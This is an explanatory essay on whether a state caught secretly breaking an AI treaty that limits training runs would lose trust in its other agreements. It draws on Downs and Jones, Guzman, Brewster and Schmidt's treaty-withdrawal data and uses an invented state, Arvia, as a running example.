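# Reputational costs of a detected treaty violation across a state's other agreements

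## What is a reputational cost, and why ask about it when an AI treaty collapses?

A reputational cost is what a state loses because its past conduct has made others less willing to rely on its promises. No world police force enforces treaties, and many scholars of international law and politics have held that fear of such losses is much of the reason states comply. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that the effect is as strong as their colleagues suppose, but they set out the usual argument. A state keeps even a disappointing agreement because any sign of unreliability would damage its present partnerships and make other states slower to enter new ones. On this view, the cooperation it would lose is worth more than the gain from one breach.

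This reasoning is unusually hard to apply to proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two or more states agree to hold back the most powerful systems, the others catch one of them secretly building such a system, and the treaty ends. The cheater has lost the treaty, but it was apparently willing to race anyway. Winning might even give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer effectively oppose it. Anyone who wants the treaty to hold therefore has reason to look for further costs, and an obvious candidate is damage to the cheater's standing in its other current and future agreements. The question is whether others would then trust its promises on trade, defence or debt less, and by enough to matter.

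### What an AI treaty might limit

Developers make modern AI systems through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model using large amounts of data. The amount of computation in a run is a useful though imperfect guide to what the finished system can do, according to the *Summary* of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for international action on AI. Inspectors can also count chips, so most proposals focus on large training runs and the hardware they use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a treaty between the United States and China that would require each side to declare any run above a set amount of computation and open it to monitoring. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. MIRI lists several ways to detect one. Inspectors could visit data centres and install cameras, and verifiers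 could estimate a chip's rough location from the time its signals take to reach known servers. Operators could log what their chips do, and verifiers could repeat a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Power use, network traffic and whistleblowers could provide further evidence. A state could try to avoid detection by spreading a run across many small data centres. Much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

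### Why the end of the treaty may not deter

The collapse penalty is what a violator loses when the broken treaty ends and the other parties stop holding back. Its size depends on how the violator ranks three situations: everyone holds back, everyone races, or it races alone while the others hold back. Secret cheating lets it race alone, and detection turns that into a general race. If a state prefers a general race to general restraint, being caught leaves it no worse off than complying would have. Such a state may have signed only to slow the others down. A state that prefers general restraint does lose from the collapse, but it may still cheat if it expects to race alone for long enough before it is caught.

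The date of discovery therefore matters a great deal. Daley writes that a regime that finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He also assumes, for his model treaty, that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. He accepts that the leading state would have no incentive to join monitoring if a large lead would be durable and decisive.

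In theory, the parties to an ordinary treaty can deter cheating by threatening to end it. In the harshest version, which game theorists call the grim strategy, the other parties respond to a single breach by ending the treaty for good and refusing to negotiate another. Downs and Jones grant that this threat should outweigh any short-term gain from cheating if the cheater cares enough about the future, but they find few if any cases in which states have used the strategy. One explanation they discuss uses the example of a cartel of oil producers. A member overproduces, the cartel dissolves, and some time later the offender points out that everyone, including its victims, would gain from restoring the production limits. If all parties can foresee this argument, the threat of a permanent break was never credible.

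An AI treaty also faces this difficulty, because states that think an unrestrained race is dangerous would have strong reasons to bargain again with the state that started it. A second difficulty is that the grim strategy works by taking away many years of future benefits, and a government that expects a decisive lead may not expect to need its rivals' restraint in those years.

### Four costs of one violation

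Arvia, an invented state, has joined an AI treaty with its main rival, Belmar, and some smaller countries. Arvia splits a forbidden training run between several data centres. An engineer reports it, inspectors confirm the report, and Arvia's government refuses to stop.

Belmar and the other parties declare the treaty dead and begin large training runs of their own. This response is the collapse penalty, and it affects only the subject the broken treaty covered. Downs and Jones distinguish such direct responses by the victims from reputation, a term they use mainly for effects that reach other agreements, come later, and involve more states.

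Corvane, a small trading country, has no AI industry and no quarrel with Arvia. It was about to sign a customs agreement under which Arvia would certify the safety of its own food exports. Corvane's officials now wonder how honest the certificates will be, and they insist on outside inspectors at Arvia's expense. Arvia has suffered a spillover cost, which is a loss in agreements other than the broken one because others now trust it less. This loss comes from a change in Arvia's reputation for compliance, which is what others believe about how reliably a state keeps its agreements, based on its past conduct. A reputation for compliance is narrower than being well thought of, since Corvane might admire Arvia's government and still want the inspectors. Downs and Jones note that lawyers also use "reputation" for a state's standing as an honourable member of the international community, and that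 no one has produced a theory of how the two are connected.

Belmar, meanwhile, suspends the tariff cuts it had granted Arvia under a trade agreement. It has no complaint about Arvia's conduct under that agreement and expects none. It chooses tariffs because they will hurt Arvia's exporters, who will press their government to shut the project down. This is a linkage penalty, a punishment in another field meant to hurt or coerce the violator. Downs and Jones give the example of the sanctions on Iraq for violating its weapons inspection agreement with the United Nations. The states that imposed them wanted to change Iraq's behaviour, much as sanctions on South Africa aimed to change its behaviour under apartheid, where no treaty was at issue.

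Arvia's neighbour Dorsa signs a defence pact with Belmar and stops selling Arvia the machines that make advanced chips, because it is afraid of what Arvia could do with the finished system. This is a threat response, in which a state arms, forms alliances or withholds help because a violation makes another state look dangerous. Dorsa would be about as afraid if Arvia had built the system without ever signing a treaty.

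From outside, the reactions of Corvane, Belmar and Dorsa look alike, since each now cooperates less with Arvia. Downs and Jones separate lost trust from punishment by looking at where a state cuts back. A partner worried about reliability protects itself by cutting back where another breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to punish cuts back where the violator will suffer most. Their example is the American threats to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over its human rights record. The United States did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other governments made no threats. If the human rights record had made China's promises in general look worthless, one would expect more states to have cut back, and in more areas.

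The test has limits, because a ban on chip sales both protects the seller and damages the buyer, and a government may want both effects. Still, the distinction matters in practice. If Arvia dismantles its project under inspection, Belmar has what it wanted and can restore the tariff cuts, and Dorsa has less to fear. Corvane's doubts may last longer, because the deception remains part of Arvia's record. A linkage penalty also needs a government willing to accept losses at home, such as the higher tariffs Belmar's importers will pay, whereas Corvane harms Arvia just by protecting itself. Much of spillover's appeal as a deterrent is that nobody has to organise it.

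Confusing the two can also lead to bad policy. Downs and Jones observe that researchers often credit reputation for cooperation that rests on fear of the victim's retaliation, and then recommend publicity as the remedy. But publicizing a breach adds little if only the victim would respond.

### Withdrawal, suspicion and proof

If its treaty had an exit clause, Arvia could have given notice, waited out the required period and then begun the run openly. That would be lawful withdrawal rather than a violation by a state that is still a member. Belmar would still lift its own limits and Dorsa would still seek allies, though Arvia would have given up its secret head start. The main difference would be in Corvane's reaction. Arvia would have broken no promise, so Corvane would have no new reason to doubt its food certificates. Corvane might still conclude that Arvia drops agreements once they become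 burdensome, and hesitate over a joint project that takes twenty years to yield benefits. Evidence about states that withdrew from treaties is therefore relevant to cheating, but it probably understates the distrust that deception would cause.

Reputation consists of other states' beliefs, so Arvia can lose trust only among states that think it violated the treaty. Belmar may abandon the treaty based on its own intelligence, but Corvane cannot see that intelligence and knows that Belmar has reasons to exaggerate. One convinced rival is enough to trigger the collapse penalty, while a large spillover cost requires many governments to believe the violation happened, even though most of them have no spies in Arvia's data centres.

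Downs and Jones are not very worried about false alarms. They think most suspected breaches are real, partly because both sides have an incentive to reduce such harmful mistakes over time. Daley's history of arms control gives more reason for concern. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley reads both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Computing clusters present a similar problem, since the same building may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Daley leaves open who both sides would trust to rule on ambiguous evidence. Arvia would surely deny everything for as long as it could, and Corvane would have little basis for judging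 the accusation until a widely credible body had ruled.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China held a first dialogue on AI shortly before their leaders met in Washington in September 2026. The summit produced eight understandings. The seventh, according to the text in Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

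The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that President Xi urged both countries to keep AI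 under human control but mentions no such military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two governments have published no binding text that limits training runs or chips. A spoken understanding without agreed terms makes a breach hard to establish, since each side can say that it understood something else.

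The September list gives some idea of where spillover costs would fall if either country signed an AI treaty and then broke it. Besides the AI dialogue, it includes reciprocal tariff reductions on 30 billion dollars of goods, cooperation against drug trafficking and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication. Each depends to some extent on one side believing the other. But an observer could easily mistake rivalry for lost trust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. There was no AI treaty for China to have broken, so similar restrictions after a future violation would be weak evidence of damage to China's reputation for compliance.

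Any estimate of how much cheating on an AI treaty would damage a state's other agreements must rely on evidence from other fields. That evidence comes from states that left treaties, deserted allies, defaulted on loans or cheated on arms control, and from experiments in which people say how they judge a violator. How much of it applies to an AI treaty depends first on an old disagreement about whether a breach in one issue area (a field of agreement such as trade, security or the environment) lowers trust in all of a state's commitments or mainly in those that resemble the broken one.

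## Does a state have one reputation or many?

Most scholars who expect wide spillover write as though each state had a single reputation, so that a breach anywhere lowers trust in all its commitments. Their critics think a state has a segmented reputation, with a separate record for each kind of agreement. Arvia, the invented state that cheated on an AI treaty, would lose trust on trade, defence and debt at once if it had a single reputation, but only on AI if its reputation were fully segmented. The narrower loss might matter little to Arvia, since it may not want any more AI agreements.

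### Why one breach might count everywhere

Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), set out an influential version of the argument for wide effects. He argues that self-interested governments often keep rules that seem to work against them because they rarely consider an issue in isolation. In his example, domestic makers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas that would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty. The government might like to help them, but it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and it expects the quotas to make that harder. Since governments belong to many such sets of rules, breaking one can harm their standing in the others.

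Much of the harm in this part of the argument comes from retaliation, and so counts as a linkage penalty. Keohane concedes that retaliation is unreliable. It hurts the state that carries it out, and when a breach hurts many countries a little, none of them has much reason to act. By the early 1980s, GATT members had used the treaty's provisions for retaliation only once, without effect. Fear of setting a bad precedent is an even weaker deterrent, because the rule-breaker keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage.

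He thinks reputation partly fills the gap because the cost of a poor record falls on the violator alone. He compares world politics with small societies that have no central authority. An anthropologist he quotes says the one public crime in such societies was often "being a bad character". The comparison suits a single reputation, since a villager with a bad character has it in every dealing. But it also assumes a small group of people who meet constantly and see what the others do. In a footnote, he adds that the incentive works only if a state's actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. A hidden training run that led to a decisive strategic advantage would undermine both conditions.

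The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes reach a similar view by a different argument. *On Compliance* (1993) assumes that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements. It argues that constantly recalculating costs and benefits takes time and effort, that officials follow established rules by habit, and that negotiators have already built each state's interests into the treaty. Their 1995 book, which Downs and Jones quote, adds that a state that goes back on a commitment damages its reputation as a reliable partner "in some degree". Chayes and Chayes treat the general propensity as an assumption rather than a finding, pointing out that nobody has a good way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

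Andrew Guzman, a law professor, gives reputation a larger role. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), he argues that a good reputation makes a state's promises more credible and so lets it win larger concessions in negotiations. He developed the idea in a 2002 article and extended it in a 2008 book, *How International Law Works*. Geisinger and Stein (2008), in *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, reproduce the book's illustration, which uses the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Each side receives 100 in every period when both comply and 80 when both violate. If only one side violates, it receives 200, because it might become able to destroy its rival's capacity to strike back, and the rival receives minus 50.

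In this example, a state that cheats gains 100 once. If the treaty then collapses, the state loses 20 in each later period of renewed racing, so the losses take five periods to cancel the gain, even for a government that gives distant losses full weight. A government that looks less far ahead would cheat if it feared only the collapse, so the other losses Guzman counts, retaliation and damaged reputation, would have to deter it.

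*The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) describes a book that compares the reputational damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which are strongest at the point of impact and weaken with distance. This is a moderate form of the single-reputation view, and it leaves open how fast the damage fades.

### National character and grand strategy

Downs and Jones found no detailed justification in the literature for the idea that a state has a single reputation, so they reconstructed two possible grounds for it. One is national character. If a state's reliability comes from something basic, such as its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position, a breach in one field is evidence about its reliability in all the others. But a fixed character should produce roughly uniform compliance, and the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others. The idea is also hard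 to reconcile with the usual claim that governments calculate the value of a good reputation and decide to build one.

The other ground is grand strategy, in which a state protects its general reputation because doing so serves its interests. The state might have good reason to be more careful in one field than another, which would explain the uneven record. But other governments would notice the pattern and rely on the state only in the fields where it is reliable, so it would end up with several reputations.

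Uneven compliance across treaties is weaker evidence against national character than it seems. Guzman points out that reputation is only one influence on a government, so compliance should vary with the temptation to break each treaty. A state with one underlying level of honesty would still break more promises where it had more to gain. Uneven compliance therefore shows only that character is not the whole explanation. Ruling character out would require evidence that a breach in one field fails to predict breaches in others once temptation is taken into account.

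### What an observer should infer from a breach

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes the disagreement more precise. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the observer is Corvane, the small trading country that was about to rely on Arvia's food certificates. Corvane believes Arvia is either a reliable state, which breaks a given agreement with probability 0.05, or an opportunist, which does so with probability 0.5. Before it learns of the AI breach, Corvane puts the probability that Arvia is reliable at 0.8.

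The breach could have come about in two ways:

- Arvia is reliable and broke the treaty anyway, with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- Arvia is an opportunist and broke it, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The total is 0.14, and the reliable case accounts for 0.04 of it. Corvane's belief that Arvia is reliable therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29.

If the same trait governs Arvia's conduct on customs, Corvane would have put the probability of Arvia keeping the customs agreement at 86% before the breach (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 63% after it. That 23-point fall could easily justify insisting on outside inspectors.

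But a state that hides a training run does not necessarily falsify food certificates. Suppose Corvane thinks there is a 0.3 probability that one trait governs both fields, and otherwise treats them as unrelated. Expected compliance then falls to 0.3 × 63% + 0.7 × 86%, or about 79%, a loss of 7 points instead of 23. A single reputation corresponds to a shared-trait probability of one and a fully segmented reputation to zero, and most writers in this debate fall somewhere in between.

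Later conduct would also change Corvane's 0.3 estimate of a shared trait. If Arvia breaks the AI treaty and then keeps a customs agreement, that combination has a probability of about 0.09 when the trait is shared and 0.12 when the fields are independent, so Corvane should lower its estimate to about 0.24. Repeated over many agreements, such updates would give a state with an uneven record several reputations.

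A long record can also protect a state directly. If Arvia had already kept ten similar promises, Corvane would be nearly certain that it was reliable, and would expect about 95% compliance both before and after the breach, even if it was sure that the trait was shared. This overstates the protection, because it assumes that a reliable state never becomes an opportunist. Still, the result fits an example from Downs and Jones. A teenager who claimed to be an expert programmer makes a mess of your website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to have him look after your house while you are away. If you have known him since childhood and he has always worked well, you conclude that he overrates his programming.

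Downs and Jones expect new states and new regimes, like the newcomer, to be unusually careful about their reputations, because partners have little else to judge them by and tend to try them out on modest agreements first. They expect this effect to fade as the record grows. The states most likely to build powerful AI systems have long records with almost everyone, which on this reasoning should narrow the damage from any one breach.

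The rates of 0.05 and 0.5 depend on how tempting the breach was. Guzman models a reputation as a threshold. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of complying is no greater than X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller burden, Y. If the burden was between Y and X, a breach makes a supposedly good state look like a bad one. If it was above X, observers expected even a good state to breach, so they learn nothing when it does. Guzman's example is a country in civil war that fails to carry out an environmental treaty because parts of its territory are unsafe for officials. By the same logic, states gain little reputation from keeping easy promises. Iceland and Lesotho, for example, would gain none by signing a treaty not to invade each other and then keeping it. Giving up a decisive strategic advantage may well be a burden above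 X, and Guzman accepts that law has little force when the stakes are that high.

### Changing costs and unequal agreements

Downs and Jones attribute uneven compliance to changes in the cost of keeping an agreement. They draw on the economist Joel Sobel's model of a relationship in which the gain from cheating varies from round to round and the other player cannot fully observe that gain. Compliance in such a relationship is never perfect. A player can build a good reputation when the stakes are low and exploit it when they rise, though Downs and Jones note that most models with changing payoffs lack this feature.

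The Chayeses argue that most treaty violations come from unclear language, a lack of capacity to comply, or unexpected social and economic change. These causes can make compliance harder, but they do not affect every treaty alike. The convention on trade in endangered species is much harder for the United States to enforce than for Switzerland, because the United States has far more territory and border traffic to watch. A mild recession might affect a government's loan repayments, its human rights commitments and its compliance with a pesticide agreement in different ways. A breach caused by one of these pressures is weak evidence of how the state will treat agreements that the same pressure does not affect.

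Treaty members may even prefer to leave room for such breaches. Many GATT members did not want aggressive enforcement because they knew high unemployment would sometimes make them want temporary tariffs. A penalty can discourage constant cheating and still be small enough to let a member break the rules in bad times. Partners who expected occasional breaches should not be much alarmed by one.

The value of an agreement matters too, because a state can tolerate a larger rise in costs before breaking a more valuable one. Suppose a fishing agreement normally leaves a state 10 better off and a trade agreement leaves it 30 better off. If a recession adds 15 to the cost of keeping each, the state breaks the fishing agreement and keeps the trade agreement. Its trade partners learn only that the added cost was more than 10. If it had broken the trade agreement, its fishing partners would have learned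 that the added cost was more than 30 and had good reason to expect the state to break their agreement too.

Downs and Jones derive their conditions for spillover from these two observations. Other states should lower their trust in another agreement only if its costs change for similar reasons and the violator values it no more than the agreement it broke. Even within environmental policy, two treaties may differ so much in clarity, expense or sensitivity to a recession that a breach of one gives no reason to expect a breach of the other.

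Downs and Jones apply the value condition to an episode in Haiti, where a small group of Haitian security forces turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a United Nations mission. An American policymaker reportedly called this a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone thought of telephoning Germany to confirm that the United States would still defend it, since German officials would never have thought Washington valued the two commitments equally. Small states that think they matter to Washington about as much as Haiti does would have more reason to worry. One disturbing implication is that reputation best protects powerful states, whose partners value them highly, and gives the least protection to the states that need it most.

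The value condition is somewhat too strict. If Germany did not know how large an adverse shock could be, even a minor abandonment should raise its estimate a little. The increase would be slight when the two commitments differ as much as these did, but Arvia's partners might find it harder to rank their agreements with Arvia by value. Downs and Jones concede that their model needs a lot of information and that governments may not make distinctions as fine as efficiency requires. Officials in a small foreign ministry might simply classify Arvia as unreliable.

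Downs and Jones offer only suggestive evidence. The United States was behind on its payments to the United Nations while it paid its share of NATO's costs, and officials in each organisation reacted to its payment record with their own organisation. NATO members cooperated against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while the United States and the European Union were in a dispute over bananas. Downs and Jones also report that the literature has virtually no examples of a breach in one field damaging a state's reputation in all the others. But damage in every other field is a very demanding standard, and scholars who assumed that a state has a single reputation had little reason to look for partial effects.

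### Where spillover should be widest

If shared costs determine how far distrust spreads, it should spread further after breaches in some fields than in others. Downs and Jones expect it to spread furthest after breaches of trade and security agreements. A recession that leads a government to break trade rules also affects its ability to keep other promises, and a major security shock is likely to disrupt both trade and human rights agreements. They expect breaches of environmental and human rights treaties to have narrower effects. They present this as a likely pattern and admit that little is known about how closely the costs of different agreements move together.

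The reasoning behind the prediction suggests that breaching an AI treaty would damage some of a state's other agreements more than others. This holds even though an AI treaty resembles a security agreement, and so seems to belong among the treaties whose breach does most damage elsewhere. Arvia might cheat because a technical discovery suddenly makes a forbidden training run worth much more. That discovery would also increase the temptation to break agreements on chip exports, shared computing or military restraint, but it would not make false food certificates any more profitable. On this account, Corvane should worry less than Arvia's partners in technology and defence.

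How much Arvia valued the treaty would also matter. If it saw the treaty as protection against a dangerous race and broke it anyway, its partners in lesser agreements under similar pressures have reason for concern. If it signed only to slow its rivals, partners can infer much less from the breach about how Arvia will treat agreements it wants. Outsiders may be unable to tell which motive Arvia had.

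The same reasoning improves the test that Downs and Jones use to tell lost trust from a linkage penalty. In their test, a state that has lost trust cuts back where it is itself exposed, while a state imposing a penalty cuts back where the violator is exposed. If the cause is lost trust, the cuts should also be concentrated in agreements that share the broken treaty's pressures, and partners the violator values little should react more than partners it values highly. Linkage penalties should instead depend on power. Downs and Jones argue that only a very large state, or a group acting together, can use such a penalty to change another state's conduct, and that it works less well against a large and powerful target. The states best placed to race for advanced AI are large and powerful, so linkage penalties should work less well against them.

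### A state's reputation and a government's decision

Everything so far treats the state as one long-lived person. Brewster objects that governments decide whether to comply, and that a government usually expects to be gone long before the state has borne all the losses from a violation. With the payoffs in Guzman's missile treaty, a government that expects to hold power for only two more periods after cheating gains 100 at once and loses 40 before it leaves office. Its successors bear the remaining losses, including most of the damage to the state's reputation.

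How much a leader cares about reputation also changes during a term. An American president may care more about the country's name abroad in the first year in office than in a re-election year. Belonging to a political party lengthens a leader's horizon a little, but parties have to win elections too. Researchers also cannot assume that leaders who lasted a long time expected to. Gerhard Schröder led Germany from 1998 to 2005, though most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator who feels secure may plan for decades, while one who faces an uprising may care about little beyond the next month. A leader who believes that losing an AI race would end the regime could have a similarly short horizon.

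Observers have to decide what a breach is evidence of. Brewster considers the charge that the Bush administration harmed the reputation of the United States by violating the Geneva Conventions in its treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If other states blame that administration's views, a successor with different views can repair the damage fairly easily. If they blame what American voters will support, repair takes several elections. If they blame the freedom that the constitutional system gives a president in wartime, only constitutional change or a long run of better practice would reassure them. In that last case the bad reputation does belong to the state, but no single government can do much to improve it, so none has much reason to protect it.

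Some research attributes reputation to individual leaders. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' decisions at home can shape what foreigners expect of them in a crisis, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. They expect a stronger effect when the domestic issue is prominent and the decision involved costs similar to those of an international crisis. Domestic politics and international crises differ more than two treaties do, but the argument still relies on similarity of costs, much as Downs and Jones's does. If they are right, partners could distrust Arvia's leader on many subjects without extending that distrust to the next leader.

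Brewster also doubts that a breach must lower trust elsewhere. A breach may reveal a change in what a government wants, and some partners may welcome the change. If a Green party wins power and breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, other states could reasonably expect it to keep environmental treaties better than the previous government did. The Bayesian example leaves out this possibility, because in it a breach in one field can only lower trust in another or have no effect.

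Brewster's sharpest criticism concerns treaties whose benefits reach every country, such as those on climate change. Guzman is optimistic about reputation here because many injured states can lower their opinion of a violator without giving anything up. Brewster replies that they can do little to act on that opinion within the same field. If a country misses its targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, shutting it out of the next climate agreement would hurt the climate more than the original violation did. She applies the same argument to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The argument is at least as strong for AI, since a successor treaty that excluded Arvia would leave a proven violator free to build whatever it liked. Any large reputational damage would have to come from other fields, where the evidence for carry-over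 is most disputed.

### Threats, promises and present interests

Some political scientists have gone further and questioned whether leaders pay much attention to past conduct, at least where a reputation for resolve is concerned, meaning what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war for its aims. In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War, comparing the predictions of deterrence theory with those of social psychology. He concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Downs and Jones agree with him that states have several, sometimes contradictory, reputations, and that decision-makers give more weight to the particular situation or relationship than to a state's overall record.

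Press (2004) argues in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. In his account, they believed the threats when the balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. In a passage from his later book that appears in Dartmouth Now's *Quoted* (2014), he argues more generally that other states will believe a threat if a country has the power and the interest to carry it out, even if that country has bluffed before. He limits the claim to credibility "at least during crises".

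A reputation for compliance differs from a reputation for resolve in ways that make these findings hard to transfer. One can improve while the other worsens. If Arvia refuses to stop its training run under threat of attack, other states may think it more resolute but less trustworthy. The available evidence also differs. In a military crisis, leaders have strong reasons to study the other side's forces and can observe many of them. Corvane learns very little about the honesty of a food certificate from the size of Arvia's army, so Arvia's past conduct may be the best evidence it can easily get. Promises to defend an ally involve both kinds of reputation, since keeping one requires a state to honour an agreement and risk war.

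Part of the argument does apply here. Corvane could ask whether Arvia now profits from honest food exports, and whether it would lose the market after a scandal. If both answers are yes, Corvane may sign despite the AI breach. In the Bayesian example, a strict version of this view means that supposedly reliable and opportunist states break agreements equally often when they face the same incentives. Corvane's belief would then stay at 0.8 after the breach, however closely the two fields were related. Even under a less strict version, the 23-point fall would be considerably smaller.

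### Guzman's reply and the questions evidence can settle

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner cited multiple reputations as a reason to doubt that reputation does much to uphold treaties among many states. Guzman replies that separate reputations make the effects uneven but not weaker overall. He imagines a United States that hopes for valuable trade agreements and has little interest in environmental ones. If only trade conduct affects its trade reputation, each trade breach damages that reputation more than it would if many other kinds of conduct also counted. International law then has more influence on American trade policy and less on environmental policy. He considers complete separation implausible, but leaves open how much one reputation affects another, and whether the divisions follow issue areas, governments or pairs of countries.

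This is a good answer to people who dismiss reputation altogether, but it is little help if the aim is for cheating on an AI treaty to hurt a state in other fields. In Guzman's example, reputation has more force within trade because conduct outside trade does not count. If the violator expected to want few AI agreements in future, an AI treaty would also resemble the environmental half of his example more than the trade half. Separate reputations could therefore support much of international law and still give an AI treaty almost no reputational protection.

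Some of this dispute is about words and working assumptions. Evidence cannot settle whether to call reputation strong because it works well in trade or weak because it works badly elsewhere. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they chose to assume a general propensity to comply because the assumption is useful. Brewster's more serious complaint is that Guzman's theory could fit almost any result. Under the theory, when the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of world trade rules, other states could have come to doubt American promises on trade, security and human rights for many years, or they could have drawn conclusions only about that administration and politically sensitive industries. Because the theory allows both, it cannot be used to determine how much reputation deterred the tariffs.

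Downs and Jones avoid much of this difficulty by saying where distrust should spread. But no result could count against their theory if a researcher who finds no spillover can then decide that the two agreements must have had different costs. A fair test has to classify agreements by cost and value before looking at how partners reacted.

With that precaution, the main disagreements become questions of fact. Researchers can ask whether states that break agreements in one field go on to break more of them in others, which would show whether a single reputation is justified. They can also ask whether partners behave as though it were, since officials may generalise too much or ignore useful evidence. If Brewster is right, distrust should fade when a new government takes office. If Press is right, it should matter little once researchers account for power and present interests. The value of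 spillover as a punishment depends on what partners do, whether or not their inference is sound. To study this, researchers could use Averell Schmidt's data on treaty withdrawals to count the agreements that other states sign, or decline to sign, with a country that has left a treaty.

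## Do other states sign fewer agreements with a state that leaves a treaty?

States that belonged to the treaty sign slightly fewer agreements with a state that leaves it, while states outside the treaty seem to sign as many as before. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, *American Journal of Political Science*, 2023) found that the remaining members ratify, or formally bind themselves to, 7–8% fewer treaties with the leaver after it leaves. The conference version of the article puts the fall at 7.9% over seven years. Schmidt does not think a damaged reputation explains this fall. Nearly all the states in the study left lawfully, so the figure may not apply to a state caught cheating.

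### How Schmidt measured the effect

The United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties, which the UN publishes in its Treaty Series. Schmidt collected the 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals recorded for 2,579 multilateral treaties (those among three or more states) from 1945 to 2010. Many of the withdrawals involved no quarrel. For example, states left the GATT when the World Trade Organization replaced it, and Greece left several economic agreements in 1981 because it was joining the European Economic Community, which already belonged to them. Excluding such cases leaves 572 unilateral exits, in which one state leaves and the others stay. The main analysis uses only the 222 that were the first exit from their treaty, because one departure often encourages more.

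Schmidt measured each state's cooperation with the leaver by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties the state ratified each year. In 1975, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's count towards the United States that year is four. Because the leaver has already joined these treaties, a lower count mainly reflects other states' choices.

This count might fall after an exit only because states are joining fewer treaties for unrelated reasons. The study therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In Schmidt's invented example, a state leaves a treaty that two of its partners belong to and four do not.

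| | Treaties joined with the leaver before the exit | After the exit | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two treaty members | 3 (1.5 each) | 1 (0.5 each) | −1.0 |
| Four non-members | 4 (1.0 each) | 2 (0.5 each) | −0.5 |

Both members and non-members of the treaty joined fewer treaties with the state that left. If the members would otherwise have followed the same trend as the non-members, the exit accounts for half of the members' decline, or 0.5 treaties per member.

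Schmidt compared each member with up to five non-members that, in the four years before the exit, had joined treaties with the leaver at a similar rate, traded with it to a similar extent, and had similar power and levels of democracy. The two groups' records moved in parallel before the exits. Schmidt also checked for a drop at false exit dates, one to five years before the real ones. A drop at those dates would suggest that relations were already failing and that the exit was only a symptom. The main analysis shows no consistent drop.

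### Members react, and outsiders mostly do not

The estimated fall in ratifications is 5.3% one year after the exit and reaches 9.8% after four years. According to Schmidt, an average treaty has about 25 members, and each joins the leaver in about 2.1 treaties in the year before the exit. At that rate, they would deposit 368 ratifications over seven years. A 7.9% fall means 29 fewer, or a little more than one per member. The loss is small but lasting, with the members' average still below its old level ten years after the exit.

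Even this modest estimate depends on the method. When Schmidt used a standard regression instead of the matched comparison, the fall was only about 2–3%. The regression can give biased results when exits happen at different times, which is a good reason to prefer the matched comparison, but the gap between the two figures means that 7.9% should not be treated as precise. The effect was also weaker between 1962 and 1991 and strongest after the Cold War, which may be partly due to how the great powers dealt with each other. If so, renewed rivalry between the United States and China could weaken it again.

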